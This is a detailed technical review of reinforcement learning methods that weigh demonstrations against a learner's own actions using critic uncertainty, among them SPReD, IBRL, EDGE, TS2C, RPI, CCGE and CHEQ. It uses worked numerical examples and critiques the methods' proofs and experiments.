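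Sjölander and Vansteelandt also object that frequentists have no principled way to decide which tests to count. Their example is a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's deaths from heart disease. One of its eight main comparisons was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. A critic added 16 secondary comparisons and corrected for all 24, but on that logic, researchers could make any significant result non-significant by running enough unrelated tests.

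A reply, *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argues that the purpose of the study determines which tests to count. It holds that the Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are rare and false positives are far worse than missed discoveries. *Providing Evidence for the Null Hypothesis in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* takes a position between the two. It holds that posterior probabilities raise no multiple-testing problem while researchers only report them, but once researchers use a rule to turn them into decisions, they have to control how many of those decisions are wrong.

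The argument from the consequences of errors seems to me more useful for a learner with a demonstrator. The Q-filter of Nair and colleagues makes 128 comparisons at every training step, and later steps can reverse its mistakes. If the learner corrected for all those comparisons, it would almost never depart from the demonstrations. A hospital that adopts a fixed treatment policy has much more reason to correct for every state in which the policy differs from its doctors' decisions.

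## How should uncertainty affect which demonstrations are imitated?

A learner can imitate each demonstration more or less strongly, depending on how sure it is that the demonstrated action is better, rather than turning its critics' scores into a yes-or-no decision. Zhu and colleagues' SPReD (Smooth Policy Regularisation from Demonstrations) does this by replacing the on-off factor in the Q-filter with a weight between 0 and 1.

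### How SPReD calculates the weight

SPReD trains one actor and ten critics. The critics start from different random settings but learn from the same batches of experience and towards the same targets. To counter overestimation, each update builds the target from the lower of two randomly chosen critics' estimates.

To update the actor, the algorithm draws 128 demonstrated states and actions. In each state, every critic scores both the demonstrated action and the action the actor would take. The algorithm turns these scores into a weight w for that demonstration, then trains the actor to reduce

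L = −λ₁ · average of Q(s, π(s)) + λ₂ · average of w · ‖π(s) − a‖²

The λ₁ term uses the learner's ordinary experience and favours actions that the critics score highly. The λ₂ term is the imitation penalty on the demonstrations, now multiplied by w. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms.

Zhu and colleagues propose two formulas for w. SPReD-P uses the estimated probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

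w = Φ( (mean(d) − mean(ℓ)) / √(sd(d)² + sd(ℓ)²) )

In the earlier near-tie, the demonstrator's action has a mean of 2.10 and the learner's has a mean of 2.09. With a denominator of 0.5, the weight is 0.51, and it falls only to 0.49 if the learner's mean rises to 2.11.

SPReD-E depends on how large the demonstrator's advantage is compared with the critics' disagreement:

w = e^(A/β) − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

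Here A is mean(d) − mean(ℓ), and β is ten times the average interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the two sets of scores. The weight is zero whenever the demonstrator's mean is lower, and it reaches 1 only when A is about seven times the average interquartile range.

In the earlier example with five critics, the demonstrator's action had an average score of 0.60 with little disagreement, and the learner's action averaged 0.65 with a lot of disagreement. Raising each of the demonstrator's scores by 0.10 puts the demonstrator's action ahead by 0.05. The table gives the imitation weight in both cases, and adds a rule under which the learner imitates fully unless its own action has a 95% probability of being better.

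| Rule | Demonstrator 0.60, learner 0.65 | Demonstrator 0.70, learner 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-filter using mean scores | 0 | 1 |
| SPReD-P | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SPReD-E | 0 | 0.02 |
| Demonstrator by default | 1 | 1 |

SPReD-E gives the demonstration almost no weight, even when the demonstrated action scores higher, because the critics' estimates for the learner's action vary so much. The demonstrated action would have to score about 1.63 higher for full imitation, but all the scores lie between 0.35 and 0.90. A small weight can still matter in training, since its effect on the actor also depends on λ₁, λ₂ and the distance between the two actions.

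### What happens when the critics know little

Neither formula makes the demonstrator's action the default. When the critics disagree widely, SPReD-P's weight is near 0.5, while SPReD-E's tends to 0, so SPReD-E needs evidence that the demonstrator's action is better before giving it much weight.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the demonstrator. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the learner 99 random recordings and one expert recording of a task in which a robot arm picks up a block and moves it to a target. The Q-filter did worse than a learner with no demonstrations, while both versions of SPReD learned the task. Early in training, most of SPReD-P's weights were close to 0.5, so it was imitating random behaviour at about half strength. After about a million interactions the weights began to separate, and most eventually fell towards zero. A learner that imitated by default would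 have copied the random recordings at full strength until its critics' estimates clearly showed they were worse.

The same default would be much safer with a competent demonstrator. But SPReD evaluates the demonstrator only through the critics, so it cannot use an engineer's knowledge that the recordings come from a reliable controller. When the critics' estimates are uninformative, the weight is still about one half or zero.

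Zhu and colleagues prove that both weights eventually vanish for any demonstrated action that is worse than the best available one. They assume that the critics' average scores converge to the correct values for the best policy, that the critics' disagreement disappears, and that the learner's policy converges to the best one. Under those assumptions the ordinary Q-filter would also stop imitating the action, so the result doesn't show that using uncertainty helps. It also doesn't establish how well the learner performs along the way, or guarantee that it will do at least as well as the demonstrator.

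### How well the Q-filter and SPReD work

The original Q-filter experiments showed large gains from combining imitation with reinforcement learning, but a less consistent benefit from the filter itself. When Nair and colleagues rewarded their robot arm only for a finished tower, it learned to stack three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for behaviour cloning alone. With a reward for each block, it succeeded in 91% of attempts with four blocks, 49% with five and 4% with six. The six-block rate rose to 32% when some training attempts started partway through a demonstration, though each six-block figure comes from a single training run.

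Removing the filter, so that the learner always imitated, slowed learning to stack three blocks and gave mixed results on taller towers. Nair and colleagues suggest that the reward for each block made the learner less dependent on demonstrations and so less affected by their flaws.

Zhu and colleagues compared SPReD with the Q-filter on eight simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand. The agent received no positive signal until it reached its goal. The researchers gave it 100 demonstrations per task, or 1,000 for stacking three blocks, and trained each method five times with different random seeds. The ensemble Q-filter makes the usual yes-or-no choice but compares the average scores of ten critics. RLPD, an earlier method, also uses ten critics, and it trains on equal shares of demonstrations and new experience. The table below shows average success rates after one million interactions, or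 ten million for stacking.

| Task | Demonstrations | Q-filter | Ensemble Q-filter | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.20 | 0.792 | 0.880 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Slide a puck | 0.53 | 0.072 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Pick and place | 0.49 | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.888 |
| Stack two blocks (FetchStack2) | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.064 | 0.920 |
| Stack three blocks | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.384 |
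| Turn a block in the hand (ManipulateBlock) | 0.86 | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.016 | 0.832 |
| Turn an egg | 0.39 | 0.056 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Turn a pen | 0.37 | 0.208 | 0.264 | 0.000 | 0.288 |

The gain on FetchStack2 is very large, and SPReD-P also did well there, at 0.840. The fourteenfold improvement that Zhu and colleagues describe for SPReD-E is relative to RLPD. The improvement is about sixfold relative to the ensemble Q-filter, which did better than RLPD on this task. On ManipulateBlock the ensemble Q-filter did slightly better than SPReD-E, and on the pen task slightly worse, but both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

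The two stacking tasks had perfect demonstrations, so the obvious alternative is to always imitate them, but the comparison doesn't include a learner that does this. It therefore shows that SPReD uses good demonstrations better than the Q-filter does, but not that a learner with good demonstrations needs to weigh them at all.

The Q-filter's 0.048 on two blocks is far below the 99% that Nair and colleagues reported for a tower of the same height, but the experiments used different stacking tasks and measures. In the earlier task, one block was already in place, and the 99% was the median of the runs' best results. The 0.048, from Zhu and colleagues, was the average at a fixed point in training.

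SPReD's advantage is smaller when rewards are frequent. The ensemble Q-filter was ahead of both versions of SPReD on three of five simulated walking and running tasks after 200,000 interactions, although Zhu and colleagues report that SPReD did best after longer training. SPReD's advantage is larger when rewards are noisy. When Zhu and colleagues changed a tenth of the failure signals in the pushing task to success signals, the Q-filter failed to learn but SPReD still succeeded.

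*APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026), from a separate group, also tested the Q-filter, on a maze navigation task. It compared the Q-filter with PARROT, which always acts through a model of the demonstrated actions, and with a new method that can switch between such a model and a policy learned from scratch. When the demonstrations suited the task, PARROT learned fastest, and the switching method was considerably faster than the Q-filter. When the demonstrations led elsewhere, PARROT failed to learn, while the switching method still succeeded. Each result rests on three runs, but the pattern fits the random-recordings experiment, since close imitation helps only if the demonstrator is worth imitating.

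### Is it the uncertainty or the smoothness?

SPReD differs from the Q-filter in that its weights are gradual and depend on how much the critics disagree. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the sources of improvement on the pick-and-place task. The Q-filter succeeded 60.8% of the time, and averaging ten critics raised this to 68.8%. SPReD-P reached 77.6% with only two critics and 83.2% with ten. They conclude that the improvement comes mainly from gradual weights and that larger ensembles add to it.

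That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. SPReD-P with two critics still uses their disagreement to set the weight, so it differs from the Q-filter both in weighting gradually and in using uncertainty. A cleaner test would add a gradual weight that ignores uncertainty, such as Φ((mean(d) − mean(ℓ)) / c) with a fixed constant c, and a yes-or-no rule that uses it, such as a lower bound on the difference. Without these, the results don't show how much each change contributes.

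Other results suggest that the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters. SPReD-E reached a success rate of 88.8% with ten critics but only 15.2% with two. The average and standard deviation reported for two critics are exactly what would result if one of the five runs succeeded 76% of the time and the other four never did. With two critics, the interquartile range is a very rough measure of disagreement. If both give similar scores, β becomes tiny, and even a slight advantage for the demonstrator can lead to full imitation.

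Zhu and colleagues also tried estimating uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to see how much its output varies. SPReD-P's weights were still gradual, but it succeeded only 60.0% of the time, about the same as the Q-filter, so gradual weights alone were evidently not enough here. But dropout also changes the critics' scores, so part of the drop may have come from worse value estimates.

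None of these experiments compares the two actions critic by critic, which would account for correlation between their scores. Zhu and colleagues tried two alternatives to the normal approximation, and both performed worse. One paired the critics at random and the other compared every critic with every other, so both lost most of the information about which critics tend to give high scores to both actions.

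### A lemma about variance

There is also a theoretical argument for gradual weights. Each batch of demonstrations pulls the actor in a slightly different direction, and training becomes unstable if this pull varies a lot between batches. Zhu and colleagues state a lemma that SPReD's weights never make the pull more variable than yes-or-no filtering does, and make it less variable if some weights lie between 0 and 1.

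The lemma as stated fails when the learner's action has a slightly higher mean score in every demonstrated state. A filter that uses mean scores then rejects every demonstration, so its pull is always zero, with zero variance. SPReD-P might instead give each demonstration a weight of 0.42. If the unweighted pull is 1 for half the demonstrations and 3 for the other half, its variance is 1, and the weighted pull has a variance of 0.42², or about 0.18. The gradual weights therefore give a higher variance than the filter, whereas the lemma would require a variance below zero.

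The proof in the appendix avoids this case by treating the filter as a biased coin. For given critic scores, it assumes that the filter accepts a demonstration with probability p, where p is SPReD-P's weight. With g as the unweighted pull, this gives

variance with the filter = average of g²p(1 − p) + variance with SPReD-P

The extra term represents the randomness that comes from treating the filter's decision as a coin flip. But when a filter compares mean scores, the same scores always produce the same decision. The assumption is more reasonable for the original Q-filter, which relies on one critic whose errors are partly random, than for the ensemble version.

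The proof doesn't cover SPReD-E, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, but they measured lower variance for both versions of SPReD than for yes-or-no filtering on the pushing task. This is useful evidence about training, but low variance alone doesn't show that a learner makes good decisions. A learner that ignored every demonstration would have no variance in its imitation penalty, and SPReD-E gets part of its reduction by using small weights.

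The appendix also analyses a different version of SPReD-E from the one used in the experiments. In the analysis, β depends on the interquartile range of both actions' pooled scores, so it stays large when the two actions have clearly different values. With Zhu and colleagues' multiplier of ten, the weight could then rise only to about 0.11 as the critics approached perfect agreement. In the experiments, β depends on the spread of each action's scores separately, so it shrinks to zero when the critics agree, and the weight rises to 1 if the demonstrator's action scores higher.

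### The case for a hard choice

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, argue against gradual weights. Their robots learn while operating, and a person watches and sometimes takes control. For each recorded state, the algorithm compares the recorded action, which may be the person's, with the action the current policy would take. It then trains the policy to imitate the action with the higher Q-value, however small the difference. When that is the policy's own action, the comparison leaves the policy unchanged.

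Their objection is that a gradual weight keeps pulling the policy towards recorded actions after the policy has become better than them. The policy then trains on behaviour that differs from what the robot will do, and small errors can carry the robot into situations the training barely covered. This is a fair objection to SPReD-P, which gave the demonstrated action a weight of 0.42 in the five-critic example even though its mean score was lower. It applies less to SPReD-E, whose weight is zero in that case. SPReD-P's weight also falls if the critics' scores indicate with more certainty that the learner's action is better.

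A hard choice depends heavily on the critics ranking the two actions correctly, and Wang and Wang change how the critics learn. Their critics train towards the total rewards that followed each recorded action, rather than towards their own estimates for the next state. This prevents inflated estimates from spreading backwards through the critic, but the totals vary more between attempts. The totals also measure something different from what the Q-filter's critic estimates, because they reflect what happened when the recorded mixture of human and robot behaviour continued. Wang and Wang average several critics to reduce noise, but don't use the disagreement between them.

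On a real robot picking up a USB plug and inserting it into a port, Wang and Wang's method reached a 99% success rate in 30 minutes with 20 initial demonstrations. HIL-SERL, an established method for learning from human interventions, took about five hours to reach 100%. The fastest version of Wang and Wang's method combined the hard choice with the new critics and planning several actions at a time. A version without multi-step planning still reached 96% in an hour, so planning cannot account for most of the speed-up. Wang and Wang don't report a comparison with gradual weights or a margin, so the results support the whole system but not their argument for a hard choice.

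They acknowledge that noisy early estimates can select bad targets and that averaging critics is only a partial remedy. The random recordings that misled the Q-filter in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are an extreme example. Human interventions are a much easier test, because people usually take over to fix something. An all-or-nothing choice seems reasonable when most recorded actions are good and the critic learns from real outcomes. When rewards are sparse and the quality of the recordings is unknown, the evidence favours SPReD.

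### Confidence in what the demonstrator would do

Some methods measure uncertainty about the demonstrator's action instead of that action's value. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action. Its method, CHAT, follows the prediction only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. Otherwise it takes a default action, which is either a random action or no action. As training goes on, the learner consults the classifier less and relies more on its own Q-values.

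In a simulated football game where three players try to keep the ball from two opponents, learners that used CHAT with a novice's demonstrations initially kept the ball 3.49 seconds longer than learners without demonstrations. An older version that ignored confidence gained at most 1.44 seconds. The confidence threshold helps when a demonstrator is inconsistent or when the classifier's prediction is uncertain in an unfamiliar situation. It cannot detect a mistake that a demonstrator makes consistently, because that mistake is easy to predict.

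Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, apply a similar idea to each part of a robot's movement. They start with a large pretrained model that proposes actions from camera images and instructions, and train a second model to predict how a person would correct each proposal. For every dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint, the second model predicts an average correction and a standard deviation σ. The learner then seeks higher Q-values while keeping the following quantity below a fixed limit:

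average over dimensions of (learner's action − predicted corrected action)² / σ²

In Zhao and colleagues' phone-charging task, human corrections were spread about three times as widely for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one, so the same departure counts about nine times as much on the consistent joint. Across four tasks, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a method that treats human corrections as ordinary training data. When the researchers replaced the separate limits with one overall limit for each state, performance stayed the same on phone charging but fell sharply on a task that involved hanging up a snack packet.

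BEE gives the learner more freedom where people's actions vary, which makes sense if several movements would work equally well. But people's actions may also vary because they are unsure what to do, and then the learner gains freedom in situations that people find difficult. The predicted σ is not enough to tell these cases apart. Zhao and colleagues add that σ is less reliable where corrections are sparse, so a small σ may reflect a lack of data rather than agreement between people.

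## Who should act at each step, the demonstrator or the learner?

SPReD's weights affect only training. When the demonstrator can respond in any state the learner reaches, the system can also choose which of them acts at each step. This choice determines both what happens next and what the critic learns, because the critic gets direct evidence only about the chosen action. If the system keeps choosing the demonstrator, it may never detect that the learner has become better.

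### Executing the higher-scoring action

*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (IBRL), whose demonstrator is a cloned policy, executes whichever of the two proposed actions has the higher Q-value. It makes the same comparison in the next state s′ when it trains the critic:

target = r + γ · max( Q(s′, demonstrator's action), Q(s′, learner's action) )

The critic is therefore trained as if whichever policy scores higher will act at each later step. In the tower task, this critic would properly credit a high swing that only the demonstrator can finish, whereas the Q-filter's critic would give that swing a low score. In simulated tests, removing the demonstrator from the training target did more harm than removing it from the choice of action.

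When a real robot had to hang a cloth on a hook, IBRL succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 65% for the cloned policy alone and 35% for the next-best reinforcement learning method. When a robot had to pick up a block at the edge of its camera's view, a position the demonstrations didn't cover, the cloned policy never succeeded and IBRL succeeded 95% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues point out that IBRL keeps comparing proposals after training, so the robot needs both the critic and the cloned policy for as long as it operates.

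IBRL aims to speed up learning. Like the Q-filter, it has no default for cases where critics disagree, because its comparison does not account for disagreement.

### The critic's blind spot

If the robot always executes the action with the higher score, it can correct scores that are too high, but scores that are too low can persist. Suppose the learner's action is worth 0.70 and the demonstrator's 0.60, but the critic scores the learner's action at 0.50. The robot executes the demonstrator's action, so the critic gets no new evidence about the learner's and may never correct its score. If the critic had instead scored a poor learner action at 0.80, the robot would have tried it and the score would have come down.

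*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* warns that the method can get stuck in this way. It offers a soft variant that picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so the learner still sometimes tries the lower-scoring action. The soft variant worked better when the learner received exact positions as input. With camera images, always picking the higher-scoring action worked well, possibly because an update for one image also shifts the critic's scores for many others.

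Berthelot and colleagues call this problem the critic blind spot and describe how it affects the actor. The actor trains on the critic's scores for the actor's own actions, but in states where the demonstrator keeps winning, those scores are based on old data and on generalisation from other states. More data doesn't help, because all new data from those states concern the demonstrator's action. The problem should be worst with a very good demonstrator, which wins in many states and for a long time.

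### EDGE's score and gate

EDGE (Expert-Driven Guided Exploration), the method that Berthelot and colleagues propose, changes both the scores and the way the system chooses between them. It gives each action a pessimistic score, the lowest estimate in the ensemble minus κ times the gap between the highest and lowest estimates:

score(a) = min Q(s, a) − κ · ( max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) )

It then lets the demonstrator act with probability

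p = σ( ( score(demonstrator's action) − score(learner's action) ) / τ )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A small τ makes the choice nearly deterministic, and a large one brings it close to a coin toss.

The five critics in the earlier example scored the demonstrator's action between 0.58 and 0.62 and the learner's between 0.35 and 0.90. With κ = 1, the pessimistic scores are 0.54 and −0.20. With τ = 0.5, the demonstrator then acts 81% of the time, even though the learner's action has the higher mean. In the other version, every critic scored the learner's action exactly 0.05 higher, so the two penalties are equal and cancel. The demonstrator still acts about 48% of the time, because the gate depends on the size of the gap relative to τ, and a gap this small barely moves it from 50% even when all the critics agree.

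EDGE gives control to neither the demonstrator nor the learner by default. Its gate chooses between their actions at random, but is more likely to pick the one with less disagreement among the critics. The gate is meant to speed up learning, and the choice is random so that evidence keeps coming in about both actions.

Berthelot and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's lead in pessimistic score never exceeds some limit Δ, the learner acts in at least a fraction 1 − σ(Δ/τ) of visits to any state. This minimum is 12% of visits when Δ is twice τ, but only about one visit in 22,000 when Δ is ten times τ. For one of their tasks they set τ to 0.17, so a lead of 1.7 would produce that lower rate. The result guarantees that the learner gets some trials, but it sets no minimum on the return.

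The gate is also less new than the score. With two actions, choosing in proportion to e^(βQ) is the same as applying a sigmoid to the difference in Q-values, with β = 1/τ. Without the pessimistic score, EDGE therefore chooses actions much as soft IBRL does. However, Berthelot and colleagues compare EDGE only with hard IBRL.

### How EDGE compares with IBRL

The experiments used four simulated tasks: flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling the levels in four water tanks, heating a glass furnace and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. The demonstrator was a conventional controller in the first three tasks and a fixed rhythm of movements in the cheetah task. Each learner built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained for a million steps. Berthelot and colleagues ran each method 100 times per task, or 50 times for the cheetah, and averaged the middle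 half of the results.

The other methods in the table choose who acts without comparing Q-values. In the handover curriculum, the demonstrator starts each attempt and hands over to the learner earlier as training goes on. In the warm start, the demonstrator acts alone for the first part of training. In Residual SAC, the learner adds a limited correction to the demonstrator's action.

| Method | Tanks | Furnace | Aircraft | Cheetah |
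|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator alone | 246 | 4,315 | 4,766 | 291 |
| SAC, no demonstrator | 243.1 | 5,406 | −6,099 | 666.9 |
| IBRL | 239.4 | 5,413 | 9,536 | 813.5 |
| EDGE | 242.7 | 5,416 | 9,409 | 751.2 |
| Handover curriculum | 239.0 | 5,405 | 9,291 | 817.5 |
| Warm start | 237.2 | 5,409 | 9,651 | 773.5 |
| Residual SAC | 250.4 | 5,424 | 3,211 | 738.8 |

EDGE did slightly better than IBRL on the tanks and the furnace, and worse on the aircraft and the cheetah. Berthelot and colleagues present EDGE as a way of testing design choices and don't claim it is the best method. They claim in the abstract that no method beats the demonstrator on the furnace, which conflicts with these figures.

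The evidence for the blind spot is weak. The blind spot should matter most on the tanks, where the demonstrator earns about as much as SAC. IBRL scored 4.3 points below SAC there, on a scale of about 240 (one-sided p = 0.031). The same test showed no deficit on the furnace, and Berthelot and colleagues then narrowed their claim to demonstrators that earn at least about 90% of what SAC does. The handover curriculum and the warm start also scored below SAC on the tanks, by at least as much as IBRL did, although neither compares Q-values, so something other than a blind spot could explain IBRL's deficit. In a further test, IBRL's training target accounted for most of that deficit and its hard choice of action for the rest.

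The case for EDGE's two changes comes from the aircraft task after 300,000 steps:

| | Hard choice | Sigmoid gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest critic estimate | 2,293 | 6,109 |
| Pessimistic score | 5,468 | 6,230 |

Either change alone produces most of the improvement, and adding the other helps little. So the experiment doesn't show that a rule needs both a measure of uncertainty and a random choice. The hard-choice version that scored 2,293 also left out IBRL's training target, so its score probably understates how well IBRL performs. IBRL itself ended up slightly ahead of EDGE after a million steps. On the tanks, all four combinations performed about equally.

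Another variant used Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each action from a normal distribution with the critics' mean and standard deviation, then executes the action with the higher draw. The demonstrator therefore acts with the same probability that SPReD-P uses as its imitation weight. This variant scored 4,265 on the aircraft, and 4,190 with ten critics, so penalising uncertainty worked better than matching the probability of improvement. The comparison favours EDGE somewhat, because the researchers tuned the shared settings for it.

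They also tuned κ and τ separately for each task. The κ that earned the highest return in trial runs ranged from 0.12 on the tanks to 4.05 on the aircraft, where a mistake can end in a crash. These values don't correspond to any chosen error rate. Pessimism also gave little protection against a poor demonstrator. When the researchers badly mistuned the aircraft's controller during training, EDGE's return fell to −4,745.

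### A teacher that intervenes

An earlier method makes the demonstrator the default when critics disagree. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, describe teacher-student shared control (TS2C), in which a fixed teacher policy can take over from a student while the student learns. The teacher acts if either of these conditions holds:

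- mean( Q(teacher's action) − Q(student's action) ) > ε₁
- variance of Q(student's action) across the critics > ε₂

The Q-values assume that the teacher takes every action after the current one. In a driving simulator where reaching the destination earned 20, the researchers set ε₁ to 1.2 and ε₂ to 2.5. The student could therefore act even when its action looked slightly worse than the teacher's, as long as the standard deviation of the ten critics' estimates did not exceed about 1.6.

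TS2C aims for both safety and faster learning. Earlier methods had the teacher intervene whenever the student's action differed too much from its own. If the teacher prefers to stay behind a slow car, this rule never lets the student overtake. TS2C permits overtaking if the critics score it well enough.

Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return that teacher and student earn together. When the teacher acts, that step loses nothing on average relative to the teacher's own policy. When the student acts, the step loses at most ε₁, since otherwise the teacher would have intervened. Adding up the discounted losses gives

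return of the pair ≥ return of the teacher − ε₁ / (1 − γ)

With the researchers' settings, the permitted shortfall is 1.2 / 0.01 = 120, six times the reward for reaching the destination. The proof also requires correct Q-values for the teacher, but the algorithm estimates them from 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving with some added noise. The variance condition is a sensible response to this, but the proof doesn't show how much protection it provides.

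A separate bound covers the student acting alone. Its return can fall short of the pair's by at most

β · R · D / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward per step, D is the average difference between the two policies on a scale from 0 to 2, and β is the share of that difference in states where the teacher intervenes. If β is 5%, this comes to 500 × R × D. When rewards are never negative, no policy can earn more than 100 × R in total, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.2. The student's safety during training therefore says little about what happens once the teacher is gone.

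In practice, students with strong, medium and weak teachers reached similar performance within 200,000 steps and went on to outperform the imperfect teachers on unfamiliar roads. They also had fewer crashes and lane departures during training than students under two earlier intervention rules. But changing the variance threshold made little difference, so the results don't show that the response to disagreement caused the students' success.

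### Different defaults for acting and learning

Robust policy improvement (RPI), from Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, handles several demonstrators of unknown quality. In each round of training, the learner acts up to a randomly chosen moment, and then one policy takes over for the rest of the attempt. To choose it, RPI estimates what each policy would earn from the current state onwards. It compares upper bounds for the demonstrators with a lower bound for the learner:

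highest of { mean + sd for each demonstrator, mean − sd for the learner }

Suppose the value networks estimate the demonstrator's value at 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the learner's at 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The demonstrator's upper bound is 0.70 and the learner's lower bound is 0.60, so the demonstrator takes over even though its mean is much lower. More uncertainty about either policy makes the demonstrator more likely to be chosen.

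RPI is meant to speed up learning, though it looks cautious. It lets a demonstrator of uncertain quality act to find out how good it is, which could be a bad idea where mistakes do real damage.

When RPI updates the learner's policy, high uncertainty makes it default to the learner instead. It judges the learner's progress against the highest mean value among all the policies, but if the standard deviation of that value exceeds 0.5, it uses the learner's own value. The two defaults are compatible because trying an uncertain demonstrator produces data, but the demonstrator's estimated value is a poor standard to learn from until those data arrive.

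Across eight simulated tasks with three demonstrators each, RPI outperformed all five alternatives, and choosing by these bounds instead of by means alone improved performance by 40% overall. The theoretical guarantee is looser. It compares the best policy found during training with a benchmark that uses the best demonstrator, or an earlier version of the learner, in each starting state, then subtracts terms for learning errors, including errors in the value estimates. It does not limit how often a departure is a mistake.

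### Optimism about both actions

Critic-confidence guided exploration (CCGE), introduced by Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Some Supervision Required*, compares upper bounds for both actions. It adds an uncertainty term U to each Q-value and calculates

k = ( [Q + U](demonstrator's action) − [Q + U](learner's action) ) / Q(learner's action)

If k reaches a threshold, usually 1, the agent executes the demonstrator's action and the actor trains to imitate it. Otherwise the learner acts and trains on the critic's scores. This is meant to speed up learning, and the learner acts alone during evaluation. When the critics disagree, the agent is meant to default to the action with more left to discover. Early on, that is often the demonstrator's action, but the learner should take control once the agent has explored the demonstrator's suggestions.

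The formula divides by the learner's Q-value, which reverses the comparison when that value is negative. This can easily happen in the tasks where each step gives a reward of −0.1 until the agent reaches its goal. If the learner's value is −5 and the demonstrator's upper bound is 10 higher, k is −2 and the agent ignores the demonstrator.

The other weakness affects the version that measures uncertainty with an ensemble. It takes the lowest critic estimate as Q and the variance as U. Variance grows with the square of the rewards, so rescaling the rewards can change who acts. In the five-critic example, the bounds are about 0.58 for the demonstrator and 0.40 for the learner, so k is 0.51. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Tai and colleagues suggest for harder exploration tasks, so the demonstrator acts. Making every reward 100 times larger would not change the evidence about which action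 is better, but the bounds would become about 60 for the demonstrator and 565 for the learner, and the learner would act.

CCGE still worked well with a suitable demonstrator. On a task with a four-legged robot, SAC tended to get stuck standing still. CCGE with a demonstrator that could mostly walk needed only about 15% as many training steps as SAC to learn to walk. With a demonstrator that was itself stuck, CCGE learned slightly more slowly than SAC but eventually got unstuck. Tai and colleagues found that the choice of demonstrator mattered far more than the method of estimating uncertainty.

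### Blending the two actions

CHEQ, from Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, mixes the two actions instead of choosing one:

executed action = (1 − λ) · controller's action + λ · learner's action

CHEQ sets the learner's weight, λ, from the standard deviation of the critics' scores for the learner's action. λ is at its maximum below a lower threshold, at its minimum above an upper one, and decreases linearly in between. CHEQ therefore defaults to the controller when the critics disagree. It never scores the controller's action, so it doesn't test whether departing from that action is an improvement. It treats low disagreement, a sign that the learner's action is familiar, as sufficient reason to trust the learner. This makes sense only if training has already steered the learner away from actions that all the critics score low.

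Blending also carries a risk that choosing one of the two actions avoids. If the controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the average of their actions steers into it. CHEQ reduces this risk by including λ in the learner's input, so the learner can adapt to how much the controller will alter its action.

The method is meant to be both safe and fast. In a simulated car race, the controller followed the centre of the track slowly and without failures. The faster-learning version of CHEQ left the track fewer than 20 times on average during training. Cramer and colleagues then tested ten trained copies on ten unfamiliar tracks. This version completed 95 of the 100 runs, a version with fewer training updates completed 97, and the controller completed them all. Both versions drove notably faster than the controller.

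In all eight failures, the critics' disagreement had risen and CHEQ had handed over to the controller, but the controller could not save the car. A controller that never fails when it drives alone may still fail from a position and speed that only the learner would reach. Uncertainty about the current action may rise too late to prevent a failure, and a fallback policy has to be safe in the states where it will take over.

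### Overriding chess players

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, study a system that can override a human chess player but has a limited budget for doing so. The player moves by default, and an override is a departure from what the player would have done. The expected gain from playing move a in position s is

gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

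where V(s) is the player's expected result from that position. Both values assume that the player makes all the later moves. The strongest move according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine, may lead to a position that only an engine can handle, so a simpler move can be worth more to a weak player.

If the system can intervene only once and the values are correct, the best policy is to wait for the position with the largest possible gain and play the best move there. With more overrides, Narayanan and colleagues use the same estimate as an approximation and intervene whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be above zero because V(s) averages over the moves the player might make. The best available move therefore always scores at least V(s), and with a threshold of zero the system would override every move.

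They estimated the values with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from online games, with the players' ratings as an input. In simulated games with a single override, moves chosen using the player's own value function beat Stockfish's choices by more than two percentage points at a rating of 800, but only about 0.3 at 2,400. With repeated overrides, Stockfish's moves became better once overrides were frequent enough, which for players rated 2,400 meant more than about 5% of moves.

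The gate doesn't use uncertainty about the network's predictions. The network estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, but not how accurate those estimates are. The threshold favours the player in close cases, but it is the same for a common opening and for a position unlike anything in the training data, so it works like a fixed margin rather than a confidence bound.

The human experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Twenty players completed 600 games, each starting just after a move chosen by a person, by Stockfish or by the new method. Narayanan and colleagues picked positions where they expected the new method to beat both alternatives by at least 20 percentage points. For players rated below 2,000, it did significantly better than both. Its advantage over Stockfish exceeded 35 points at the lowest ratings, but it had none at the highest.

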